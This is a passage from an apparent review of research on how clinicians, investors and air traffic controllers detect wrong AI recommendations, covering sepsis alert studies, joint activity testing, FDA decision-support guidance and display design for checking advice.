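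It also matters when clinicians see the information. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, cites one sepsis model that detected only 26% of cases but wrongly flagged only 2% of patients without sepsis, and another that detected 90% of cases but wrongly flagged 36%. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, the first model would detect 13 cases and wrongly flag 19 patients, while the second would detect 45 cases and wrongly flag 342 patients.

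| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 13 | 45 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 37 | 5 |
| False alarms | 19 | 342 |

Most of the first model's errors are missed cases, which trigger no alert. A display that opens only with an alert would not help nurses find the 37 patients the model misses, so they would need to see the trends all the time. With the second model, staff would have to check 387 alerts to find 45 real cases, so each check would have to be quick. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, one nurse wanted to know the reason for an alert, the patient's earlier trend, and how the pattern applied to that patient. This is a reasonable request for a single alert, but staff would have a lot to read if they needed all of it for each of the 387 alerts.

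### Nurses who had the data and followed the prediction

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study of what happens when a misleading prediction appears beside a patient's data. In the study, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

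According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every participant saw a visualisation of a patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it.

| Condition | What the AI added |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Prediction | A percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care |
| Annotations | Marks that highlighted relevant parts of the patient's data |
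| Both | The percentage and the marks |

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

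The percentages describe changes in how well nurses told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, a group gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A fall of 100% would close it, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, so the group would worry slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

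Showing the patient data did not prevent this collapse, and a lack of information can't explain it. Nurses who used the same visualisation without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm struggled with. The data contained the answer and nurses could read it, but a misleading percentage beside it led people to the wrong conclusion.

Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that the AI changed how they assessed the patient. The researchers don't think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. In 1997, Smith, McCoy and Layton reached a similar conclusion about flight planners.

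The annotations came from the AI, so they were a weaker check than the underlying readings. Even so, they sometimes didn't support the prediction beside them, and participants followed the prediction anyway. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The pilots who found it hard to ignore a red runway had a similar experience. A less prominent bar might have had less influence, but the experiment didn't compare bar designs.

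No group saw the prediction without the patient data, so the data may have helped a little, and nurses who saw only a misleading percentage might have done even worse. The participants also had no patient to visit and no colleague to ask. They could not have discovered a catheter, as Hart did, unless the visualisation showed it.

### Joint activity testing

Morey and colleagues call their method joint activity testing. It starts with a range of challenging cases from the work itself, which must include some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The researchers examine how human performance changes as the AI gets better or worse, rather than combining the results into one average.

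A rough calculation shows why. Take the middle of each range above, so that nurses improve by 60% when the prediction is right and get worse by 108% when it is misleading. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100 and misleading in the other five, the average change is

$$0.95\times 60\%-0.05\times 108\%\approx 52\%.$$

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system. It would not learn that in five cases out of 100 its nurses could no longer tell who was in danger. (The calculation treats every case as one of the two extremes, whereas most real predictions would fall somewhere between them.)

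Morey and colleagues therefore propose, as two minimum requirements, that developers measure how people and AI perform together and that they do so using cases where the AI's performance is strong, mediocre and poor. In AI Frontiers, they add that fixing each failure found in testing is not enough, because no test covers every situation and a fix can introduce new problems. They would rather help staff recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

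The method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm, and choosing the cases takes expertise. Most of the group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. But the method is well suited to domain displays. Researchers could give one group of nurses the wrong predictions alone and another group the same predictions with the patient's trends. This comparison would settle the question the 2025 experiment left open.

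The group is also drawing up design principles, the first of which is that a machine should show people where it doesn't match the world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. A heart rate chart can do this because it shows a rising heart rate regardless of the algorithm's output.

### VBridge: from a feature back to the record

The nurses had to connect the prediction to the record themselves. *VBridge* (2021) displays those connections on screen for a model that predicts complications after surgery.

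Clinical prediction models usually work from features, such as the average heart rate over some period, that software has condensed from a patient's record, rather than from the record as a clinician would read it. A clinician who sees "mean heart rate, 88" on a SHAP chart may not know which measurements it summarises or what else was happening at the time.

VBridge first shows the clinician a hierarchy of features, with related ones grouped together. The clinician can open a group to see the individual features and their contributions to the prediction. They can then follow a link from a feature to the measurements behind it and view those in the context of the patient's record.

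The case of the man recovering from bowel surgery shows how the last stage could expose an error. His four heart rates average 88, so a model that uses only the average can't distinguish him from a patient with four readings of 88. A clinician who follows the link sees that his readings climbed from 78 to 98.

The links are less helpful for finding facts that the model never used. A clinician who starts from the list of features may check each one, find them all accurate, and still miss the dialysis catheter because it is not on the list. The record is independent of the model, but the clinician is using the model's explanation to choose where to look first.

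All four clinicians who tried VBridge praised its hierarchy for sparing them unnecessary detail. One said the links made it easy to connect features with the corresponding results. Another expected to make more accurate decisions with it, and two suggested it for junior doctors. The designers noted that no standard exists for grouping medical features and that the forms clinicians already use to communicate could supply one. These opinions are useful, but the 2021 study did not measure whether VBridge helped anyone reject a wrong prediction.

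A more recent study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), measured the diagnostic accuracy of 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who used a tool called AICare. Their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate, but their confidence in their decisions rose significantly (p = 0.018). With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

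Clinicians came to trust AICare by checking it, for instance by confirming that the features it treated as important matched known disease mechanisms. Like looking at the weights in the airport program, this tests the model more than the individual prediction. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

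### Putting published research beside the advice

Clinicians also check each other's suggestions without asking how a colleague's brain works. Yang and colleagues, in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), found that they often refer to scientific papers, and designed a display to imitate this practice.

*When Do Doctors Trust the AI's Recommendation* (2023) describes a screen that first shows the clinician information about the patient, including medical history and laboratory results. The AI's diagnosis and suggested treatment come next, followed by relevant studies with a short summary of each. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to find and summarise the studies. They wanted the research to show whether a suggestion was well supported and suited to the patient.

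An earlier prototype from the same line of work, *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), mentions a framework that helps to explain how this check could work. Clinicians learn to break a medical question into the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends a large volume of fluid for the woman in Henderson, and the display cites a trial in its favour:

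| Part of the question | The trial | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with sepsis and working kidneys | A woman with sepsis who is on dialysis |
| Intervention | A large volume of fluid at once | The same |
| Comparison | A smaller volume | The same |
| Outcome | Survival after 28 days | Survival, but also the risk of fluid in the lungs |

The trial is hypothetical, but the first row shows how a real study could reveal wrong advice. The evidence supporting the recommendation comes from people who differ from this patient in an important way.

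The summary "early fluids improved survival in adults with sepsis" would hide the difference. The reader would have to open the paper to find its exclusion criteria, and a clinician who believed the summary might not bother. If the software searches only for papers that support the AI's suggestion, it will probably find some, just as the language models in Wang and colleagues' experiment could produce an argument for a wrong answer. If the AI has misread a laboratory result, even excellent papers may concern a disease the patient doesn't have.

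In an interview with Healio, *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023), Yang said the team had built prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Clinicians in these specialties appreciated the evidence and preferred it to an explanation of how the AI worked. Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague* reports that Yang thought teaching how an AI makes its predictions was not enough. The clinicians' preference makes sense, because they know how to criticise a clinical trial but few could do the same with a neural network. However, the preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

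Many medical systems built on language models now retrieve sources before they answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, covers 157 studies of such systems. Researchers used automated measures in 117 of the studies, human evaluation in 94, and a formal safety evaluation in 45. Retrieving the right paper helps a clinician who reads it, but a high retrieval score doesn't measure whether clinicians who see a wrong recommendation with respectable citations will open any of them.

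### Ignoring, trusting or negotiating with sepsis advice

So far, "accepting" or "rejecting" advice has mostly meant a single choice, but treatment for sepsis usually has several parts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues built an interface that recommended sepsis treatments and explained its recommendations. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians used it to make decisions about real patient cases.

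The explanations generally increased confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored its recommendations and some trusted them, but clinicians also often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers called "negotiation".

If the AI recommends fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, a clinician treating someone on dialysis might start the drug, withhold most of the fluid and reassess the patient in half an hour. This may be the best of the three responses, but it is as hard to score as the air traffic controllers' habit of accepting a heading and then adjusting it.

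Sepsis makes scoring even harder, because treatment varies widely between clinicians and a patient can die after receiving the best possible care. It would help to include some recommendations with a definite fault, such as a full dose of fluid for a patient with kidney failure, and record how clinicians responded to the faulty part.

To support negotiation, the display could put separate evidence beside each part of the recommendation. A clinician could then check the fluid against the patient's kidney function and the drug against the blood pressure. These checks are harder when the display shows a single risk score with a single chart beneath it.

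### Suggesting the next test

A clinician who doubts a sepsis alert may not have enough information to tell whether it is right. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) first examined why clinicians had abandoned a sepsis prediction module in their hospital's record system. The researchers concluded that AI should support the steps that lead to a decision, such as gathering data, rather than only offer a final answer that competes with the clinician's.

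The redesigned system, SepsisLab, shows how likely the patient is to have sepsis now and how likely they are to develop it soon, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. It then suggests which missing laboratory tests would reduce that uncertainty most.

A simplified example shows why some tests are worth more than others. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis. A lactate test measures a substance that can build up when tissues are short of oxygen. If lactate is high in 70% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it, a high result raises the chance to

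$$\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{0.7\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=60\%.$$

A normal lactate result lowers the chance of sepsis to about 14%. If another test is positive in 50% of patients with sepsis and 40% of those without it, a positive result raises the chance only to about 35%, and a negative one lowers it to about 26%. If the clinician would start treatment at 40%, only the lactate test could change the decision.

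A new test result also meets one condition for a good check better than most displays do, because it adds a fact that neither the clinician nor the AI had before. The lactate level that the laboratory reports does not depend on whether the AI was right. The choice of test is less independent, because SepsisLab suggests tests that reduce uncertainty about sepsis. It may not suggest a scan that would reveal internal bleeding, so a clinician who follows its suggestions could become very certain about whether the patient has sepsis when the actual problem is bleeding.

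Tests also take time, and a patient with suspected sepsis may need antibiotics before the results arrive. Six clinicians evaluated the prototype and liked the approach. Like VBridge and the display by Yang and colleagues, the prototype still needs a study in which some of the predictions are wrong.

### The US test of independent review

American law gives developers a reason to make their software's advice checkable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that doesn't meet this condition counts as a device and falls under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight.

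In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in its current form on 29 January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it must allow independent review.

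To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, identify the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. These recommendations combine a domain display with a model explanation. They are not binding, and a developer can choose another approach that allows independent review.

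The FDA gives an example of an acceptable program that ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies. The program explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports with a brief summary of each study's strength, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. It also shows the drugs' warnings. The FDA considers a similar program for depression unacceptable because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches.

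Yang and colleagues' display would therefore need more than a short summary of each paper. The extra requirements are sensible, since the full report is where a doctor would find that a trial had excluded patients on dialysis. Another acceptable program compares the daily step counts of a patient with lung disease to those of similar patients and flags days with missing data. VBridge's links and SepsisLab's missing tests could supply some of what the FDA wants, but each system would still have to meet the other three criteria.

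### Why a sepsis alarm fails the test

Sepsis software has two problems that a better display can't solve. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is critical and urgent. It also lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device.

Whether a program can avoid enforcement depends on the decision it supports, and sometimes on small changes to the program. A program can avoid enforcement if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. At a public briefing in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA official said that not every warning about the next 24 hours would disqualify a program, and that use in an acute care setting would not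 by itself do so. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance does not define "time critical."

The second problem is that trends are among the best ways to spot a wrong sepsis prediction, but software that interprets them will often need FDA oversight. The FDA calls repeated measurements of a signal a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails the first criterion. A program that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is therefore a device, while one that interprets a daily set of blood tests and offers options for fluids may not be. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous monitoring.

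This seems a reasonable outcome for urgent alarms, because a nurse can't always check them. The law assumes that checking is more feasible for slower decisions. The FDA warns that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. But this bias can also occur without urgency, as it did in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment.

### Being able to check and actually checking

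The FDA's criterion concerns what developers intend a display to make possible, so a display could contain everything the agency recommends and still leave clinicians as exposed to AI errors as the nurses in Morey and colleagues' experiment were.

The FDA recognises part of this problem. In its guidance, it recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload, and says that developers may need to test usability. Asked at the briefing what evidence would be suitable, the FDA official had no specific test to recommend but said the agency might request evidence if it doubted that a product met the criterion. Developers could provide this evidence through joint activity testing, in which they would show clinicians a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and measure whether the information on the screen helped the clinicians tell them apart.

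The same briefing confirmed that software that uses a language model can meet the fourth criterion if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Developers would need to test whether clinicians notice when the cited papers don't support the advice or don't apply to the patient.

The FDA is considering separate rules for medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports that approach. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because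 providers think developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

The providers have a point about the parts of the FDA's list that describe the algorithm. A nurse on a night shift has no practical way to judge whether a developer tested its model on suitable patients, but can see that a heart rate has climbed for six hours or that a patient is on dialysis.

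## Effects of expertise, time pressure and the amount of information

A nurse who reads on a screen that a patient is on dialysis knows how that affects giving intravenous fluids, but someone without medical training could read the same word and see no reason to question the fluids. A display for novices therefore has to explain the facts as well as show them. Experts already know what the facts mean, but they may have only seconds to look at the display.

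### Investors without financial training

People who know less about a subject seem to follow AI advice more readily. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment on personalised AI advice with 240 participants. The 152 who rated themselves beginner or intermediate investors moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 who rated themselves advanced or expert (p = 0.034), although the more experienced group rated the AI higher on "moral trust". The analysis was exploratory, and moving towards advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

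Novices may also find it harder to learn when to stop relying on a system, since they get no warning from errors they don't recognise. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed the output of an image classifier that was equally accurate for everyone but made its errors either early or late. People who knew the subject lost trust if they met errors early, but adjusted their trust as they went along if the early outputs were right. Novices relied on the system too much.

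If an AI system recommends lending to someone who already spends 45% of their income on debt payments, a loan officer would probably want to know more. A novice may not know whether 45% is high, so besides the figure, they need to know at what level lenders start to worry, and why.

In the doctoral thesis *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen (2022) tested whether supplying this kind of knowledge helps. Dikmen chose what to supply by analysing the work domain, which is also the first step in designing an ecological interface. Sixty people made investment decisions with an AI assistant. Some were given domain knowledge on a separate display, some had it built into the assistant, and some were given none.

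People with domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and they performed better overall. General scepticism could also have reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but it would have made them reject correct advice too. Since they performed better overall, they probably gained more from rejecting wrong advice than they lost from rejecting any correct advice.

Domain knowledge had little effect on people's opinions of the AI, so a study that measured only self-reported trust could have missed most of the benefit. In an earlier online study of credit approval with 100 people, Dikmen found that adding domain knowledge to explanations somewhat improved people's opinions of the AI, depending on the context.

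In principle, a separate display has the advantage of making it obvious that a general rule about debt does not depend on the assistant. If the rule appears inside the assistant, a novice may mistake it for part of the assistant's argument, or mistake the argument for a general rule.

Adding a prediction about the domain may have the opposite effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending (loans between individuals). In every condition, participants followed correct recommendations more often than wrong ones, but they tended to distinguish the two less well when the screen also showed the outcome that the AI predicted. If the model has misjudged the borrower, its predicted outcome will probably be wrong too, even though it sounds like information about the loan. The results were preliminary,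 and participants' decisions were about equally good in all conditions.

### Novices in air traffic control

Designers usually make ecological interfaces for experts. *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such displays can help people with no background in the work. The researchers recruited 45 students who knew nothing about air traffic control and taught them with recorded videos and a quiz.

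The researchers had designed two displays that add altitude to the kind of information in a solution space diagram. Both use a round chart to show aircraft that are in conflict. One resembles a clock, with the time left before a conflict plotted around the dial and altitude plotted outwards from the centre. The other swaps the two. A small diagram around each aircraft shows which headings and rates of climb would lead to a conflict.

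Each student used one of these displays and a simplified version of an ordinary controller's screen. The ordinary screen listed the conflicts but didn't show how to solve them, so students had to calculate a solution or try things until the warning disappeared. They first answered ten questions about a traffic scene. The table gives the median results.

| Group | Time with new display | Time with ordinary display | Errors with new display | Errors with ordinary display |
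|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-style chart | 289 seconds | 457 seconds | 1.5 | 5 |
| Swapped chart | 265 seconds | 498 seconds | 1 | 4 |

The students then had to resolve five conflicts in simulated traffic, and they finished sooner with the new displays. With the ordinary screen, 12 of the 38 students in the analysis tried to move on before resolving the least urgent conflict. None of those 12 skipped a conflict with the new display, though one other student did. Students rated their workload about the same with each display.

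Students found it easier with the ordinary screen to tell whether two aircraft were meeting head-on or one was catching up with the other, because the screen showed their positions directly. The swapped chart also seemed to make students more likely to solve conflicts out of order of urgency. The number who did so rose from one with the ordinary screen to six with the swapped chart, but fell with the clock-style chart, which contained the same information as the swapped one.

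Zohrevandi and colleagues excluded seven students from the analysis for being unusually slow. These students may have found the new displays hardest to learn, so the results could make the displays look easier for novices than they are.

The researchers also compared the students with 14 professional controllers from an earlier experiment, seven for each new display. The students were generally faster, but with the clock-style chart their median error rate was 15%, compared with zero for the controllers. Controllers spent longer pointing at the small diagrams, perhaps because they were weighing alternatives. Both groups did better with the new displays than with the ordinary screen, and Zohrevandi and colleagues concluded that the benefits came more from the drawings than from the users' expertise.

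The students received no AI recommendations, so the experiment measured how well they understood the traffic and solved problems. A student who can see that a heading leads to a conflict could reject advice to take that heading, but might not. The nursing participants in Morey and colleagues' experiment could read the patient data but still followed misleading predictions.

### What remains when the display is gone

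A display, like a calculator, can help people without teaching them anything. To find out whether people learn from a display, researchers have to take it away. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) did this with the solution space diagram and 16 aerospace students.

All the students learned five rules of thumb for resolving conflicts. For example, if two aircraft of different speeds are on crossing paths, the controller should turn the slower one so that it passes behind the faster one. This rule works because there is usually more open space behind the faster aircraft and the turn is small. Half the students also had the diagram, which shows these reasons.

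Training took two half-days with a day in between. On the second half-day, the students who had been using the diagram practised for about an hour without it. Everyone then resolved conflicts in five short scenes on an ordinary radar screen. In two of the scenes, a third aircraft made the rule of thumb the wrong choice. Borst and colleagues removed one unusual participant from each group, leaving seven in each.

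All 14 students kept the aircraft safely apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised or resolved conflicts. The clearest difference was in efficiency. In four of the five scenes, aircraft guided by students who had trained with the diagram flew significantly fewer extra miles. In the fifth, some of these students sent aircraft back on course too early and had to correct their courses.

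The students thought aloud, and two evaluators classified their reasoning without knowing which group each student belonged to. Students who had trained with the diagram weighed different solutions against their wider goals in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 for the others. For instance, one student considered how a turn would affect a third aircraft and then made the turn smaller to save distance.

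This evidence of deeper thinking is encouraging but limited. The evaluators relied on what students happened to say, and nobody tested whether another analyst would have classified the comments the same way. The diagram group also tended to respond more slowly, though not significantly. Borst and colleagues acknowledge that losing a familiar display may have confused them, which could explain some of the extra effort.

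The scenes that broke a rule of thumb come closest to a test of wrong advice, because students had to notice that something they had learned didn't apply. In one of them, three of the seven students without diagram training chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven with it. If the training made no difference, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the diagram group would be

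$$p=\frac{\binom{7}{3}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{7}{4}\binom{7}{0}}{\binom{14}{4}}=\frac{280}{1001}\approx 0.28.$$

In the other scene, one student in each group chose wrongly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training with the diagram helps people spot exceptions.

It also provides little evidence about lasting learning, because the students had last used the diagram only about an hour before the test. In earlier experiments with a simulated industrial process, people used an ecological display for six months. Some gained a deeper understanding, while others learned to work the display without thinking about what it meant. People who learn in this second way might do well until the display fails or leaves something out.

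### Controllers who want the simplest screen

Professional controllers can read a detailed display, but they may not have time. In ARTIMATION, the European project mentioned earlier, controllers compared three ways of presenting a recommendation. The recommendations came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines possible solutions to find better ones. It favoured short routes, few instructions and as little time in conflict as possible.

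- The simplest display, called the Black Box, showed the recommended routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The Heat Map added green areas for routes that the algorithm had found safe and red areas for those it had found too close to other aircraft.
- The Storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with an alternative, and what the controller would have to do if they delayed.

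Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) report in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* that eight of nine controllers with more than ten years' experience preferred the Black Box. The table shows the controllers' average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Statement | Black Box | Heat Map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
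| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The controllers liked the Black Box most but felt slightly more confident and better informed with the other two displays. With nine people, the differences in the last two rows are too small to mean much. Hurter and colleagues conclude that more explanation increased situation awareness, but the ratings measure only how aware the controllers felt. The researchers did not report how good the controllers' decisions were with each display.

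In interviews, controllers gave time pressure as the main reason for their preference. One said, "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". They also complained about clutter and the use of red, which on their screens means that immediate action is needed. Four of the nine saw no need for the tool when only two aircraft were in conflict but thought the Black Box could be useful with three or more.

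Hurter and colleagues recommend that controllers use a simulator to learn to trust the tool and understand its limits, then use the simplest display at work and open the details if they want them. But some of the controllers worried that once they trusted the system, they might carry out its suggestions without checking. Training can teach controllers how often the system is right, but not whether its advice about a particular pair of aircraft is right.

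### What the green areas leave out

The heat map shows only routes that the algorithm tested, although it marks safe and unsafe airspace as a domain display does. If the algorithm did not test turning an aircraft left, the area to the left may be blank even though it is safe. A solution space diagram covers every heading the aircraft can fly, so a controller can use it to find a solution the algorithm missed. Zou and Borst's taxonomy places explored solutions, such as those on the heat map, under engineering transparency.

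Some of the colours also depend on the recommendation. Where a green area overlaps a red one, an aircraft can pass safely only if the other aircraft changes course enough. A controller who rejects that change can no longer rely on the green area. Red marks any route that brings two aircraft within 7 nautical miles of each other, although the legal minimum is 5, so a legal route with 6 miles of separation would still appear red.

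The Black Box also contains some information about the situation, because it shows the predicted smallest distance between the aircraft, which a controller can compare with the radar picture. The controllers therefore rejected two crowded pictures that mainly showed the algorithm's work, not domain displays in general.

### Lower workload with the heat map

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) also tested the Black Box and the Heat Map, with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. It compared what the participants said with a measure of how hard they were working.

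Participants wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. As people work harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to become stronger and alpha waves further back tend to become weaker. The researchers therefore estimated mental workload as a ratio:

$$\text{workload}=\frac{\text{theta activity at the front}}{\text{alpha activity at the back}}.$$

The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and there was no sign that the effect differed between experts and students. The display accounted for only about 1.6% of the total variation in the readings, mainly because people differed so much from each other, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals.

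So the display that experts had called cluttered may have made their work slightly easier. This could be because the green and red areas spared people some calculation, or because people trusted the picture and checked less. Cartocci and colleagues did not report whether participants made better decisions or caught wrong advice, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

Stated preferences depended partly on how the researchers asked. In the questionnaires, people were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than with the Black Box (p = 0.048). In the interviews, experts favoured the Black Box, while students generally preferred the heat map but were open to both. Experts were less willing than students to use the tool with either display. Some experts said the algorithm missed parts of their own strategy, such as sharing delays fairly among several flights.

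Students may have been less attached to established habits, or less aware of what the algorithm left out. Both experts and students thought the heat map was more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic. Some worried that trainees who used AI too early might copy its approach before developing their own.

### What operators want when automation fails

Zou and Borst asked 12 controllers and 12 drone experts to rate 20 kinds of information in three situations: a simple case with one drone, a case with many drones, and a case where the system failed to find a route. Participants first read descriptions of the information and later saw pictures of how it might look.

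When many drones were in the air, participants found details of the algorithm's search even less useful than in the simple case, because they feared having too much to read. But heavy traffic also makes conflicts more likely, so there is more need to check. When the automation failed, participants wanted almost all the information, including the search details, although they would have the least time to study it then.

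After seeing the pictures, controllers rated the information as less useful than before in the simple case but more useful in the complex one, while drone experts rated it as less useful in both. Nobody used the displays with live traffic, so opinions might have changed again with experience. More than half of the participants expected the extra workload to be manageable, but the survey could not test this.

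The answers suggest that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. Participants rated a wind map as the least useful piece of domain information. Zou and Borst suggest showing where the wind would make it unsafe for a particular drone to fly. This would use the same data, but the operator would not have to relate wind speed to the drone's performance.

Drone experts and air traffic controllers disagreed about probabilities. The drone experts liked to see the chance that two aircraft would come too close, while one controller said that air traffic control doesn't work with probabilities. Controllers cared more about where the aircraft would come too close and how small the distance between them would be. A display that suits one group of experts may therefore show another group numbers they don't use.

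### Always visible, on request or in stages

Participants did not agree on when the information should appear. Controllers tended to prefer clicking on an aircraft or pointing at it, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts more often wanted a single switch for all aircraft, or a system that decided for them. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings.

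| When information appears | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always | It can raise a doubt that nobody had | It clutters the screen, and people may stop noticing it |
| On request | It keeps the screen clear and lets people choose the details | People may not ask for it when the advice looks normal |
| In stages | It spreads the reading over several steps | People may stop before they reach the fact that matters |

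Zou and Borst describe how an operator could investigate a failure in stages. Suppose the system can't find a new route for a drone. The operator first checks the old route and sees that it would conflict with an arriving aircraft, then checks the domain constraints, such as a low battery or a strong headwind. If these don't explain the failure, the operator inspects the algorithm's search and may find that its grid was too coarse to fit a route between two obstacles.

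With this order, an operator who finds a flat battery at the second step doesn't have to learn about the search. But an operator who finds one plausible cause may overlook another, for example by blaming a headwind when a coarse grid also contributed.

Zou and Borst recommend providing transparency on demand, as Hurter and colleagues do for live operations. Neither study measured whether people work better this way than with the information always on screen.

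### When nobody suspects an error

If a display hides information until someone asks for it, people may not ask when a recommendation is wrong, because a wrong recommendation often looks normal. In Zou and Borst's failure case, the system produced no route, so everyone knew that something had gone wrong. The pilots bound for Hamburg had no such signal when the program recommended Hanover.

People sometimes leave evidence unopened even when they have time, as some did in Kornowicz's experiment on estimating incomes.

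A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Twenty of the wrong ones look odd, and the operator opens the domain display for 90% of those. The other 30 look normal, and the operator opens the display for only 10%, as for the 950 right ones. When the operator does look at a wrong recommendation, the display reveals the error 60% of the time. The operator then catches

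$$0.6\,(0.9\times 20+0.1\times 30)=12.6$$

errors on average. Someone who read an always-visible display every time would catch 30.

However, people may not read a display that is always on the screen. If they looked at it for only 42% of recommendations, chosen without regard to how odd the advice seemed, they would catch no more errors than with the display on request. At ten seconds a look, checking it for all 1,000 recommendations would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for the 116 times the operator opened the display on request.

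Software could open the display automatically when it detects a problem, as some of Zou and Borst's participants wanted for certain information. This would work for faults that designers can describe in advance, such as a low battery. But if the system that gives the advice also controls when the evidence appears, the display may stay closed when the advice is wrong but the system's confidence in it is high.

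A compromise is to keep a small part of the domain display visible and show the rest only when the user clicks for it. In air traffic control, the screen could always show the recommended heading against the conflict zones of nearby aircraft. A controller would then quickly see whether the heading led into a zone, and could click on that zone to find out which aircraft caused it. The algorithm's search could stay hidden unless the controller wanted to know why it had missed a better route.

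The small part has to include something that could reveal an error. In the 2017 experiment with faulty position data, controllers might well have preferred a tidier screen with only the recommended heading and a green tick, but it would have hidden the misplaced zone.

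## How studies measure understanding of the situation

To find out whether someone would notice a misplaced conflict zone, researchers have to test what controllers know, record how they reason or watch what they do. Asking controllers which screen they prefer doesn't show this. Results from the three methods often disagree, so the choice of method can determine whether a display seems to work.

### Questions during a pause

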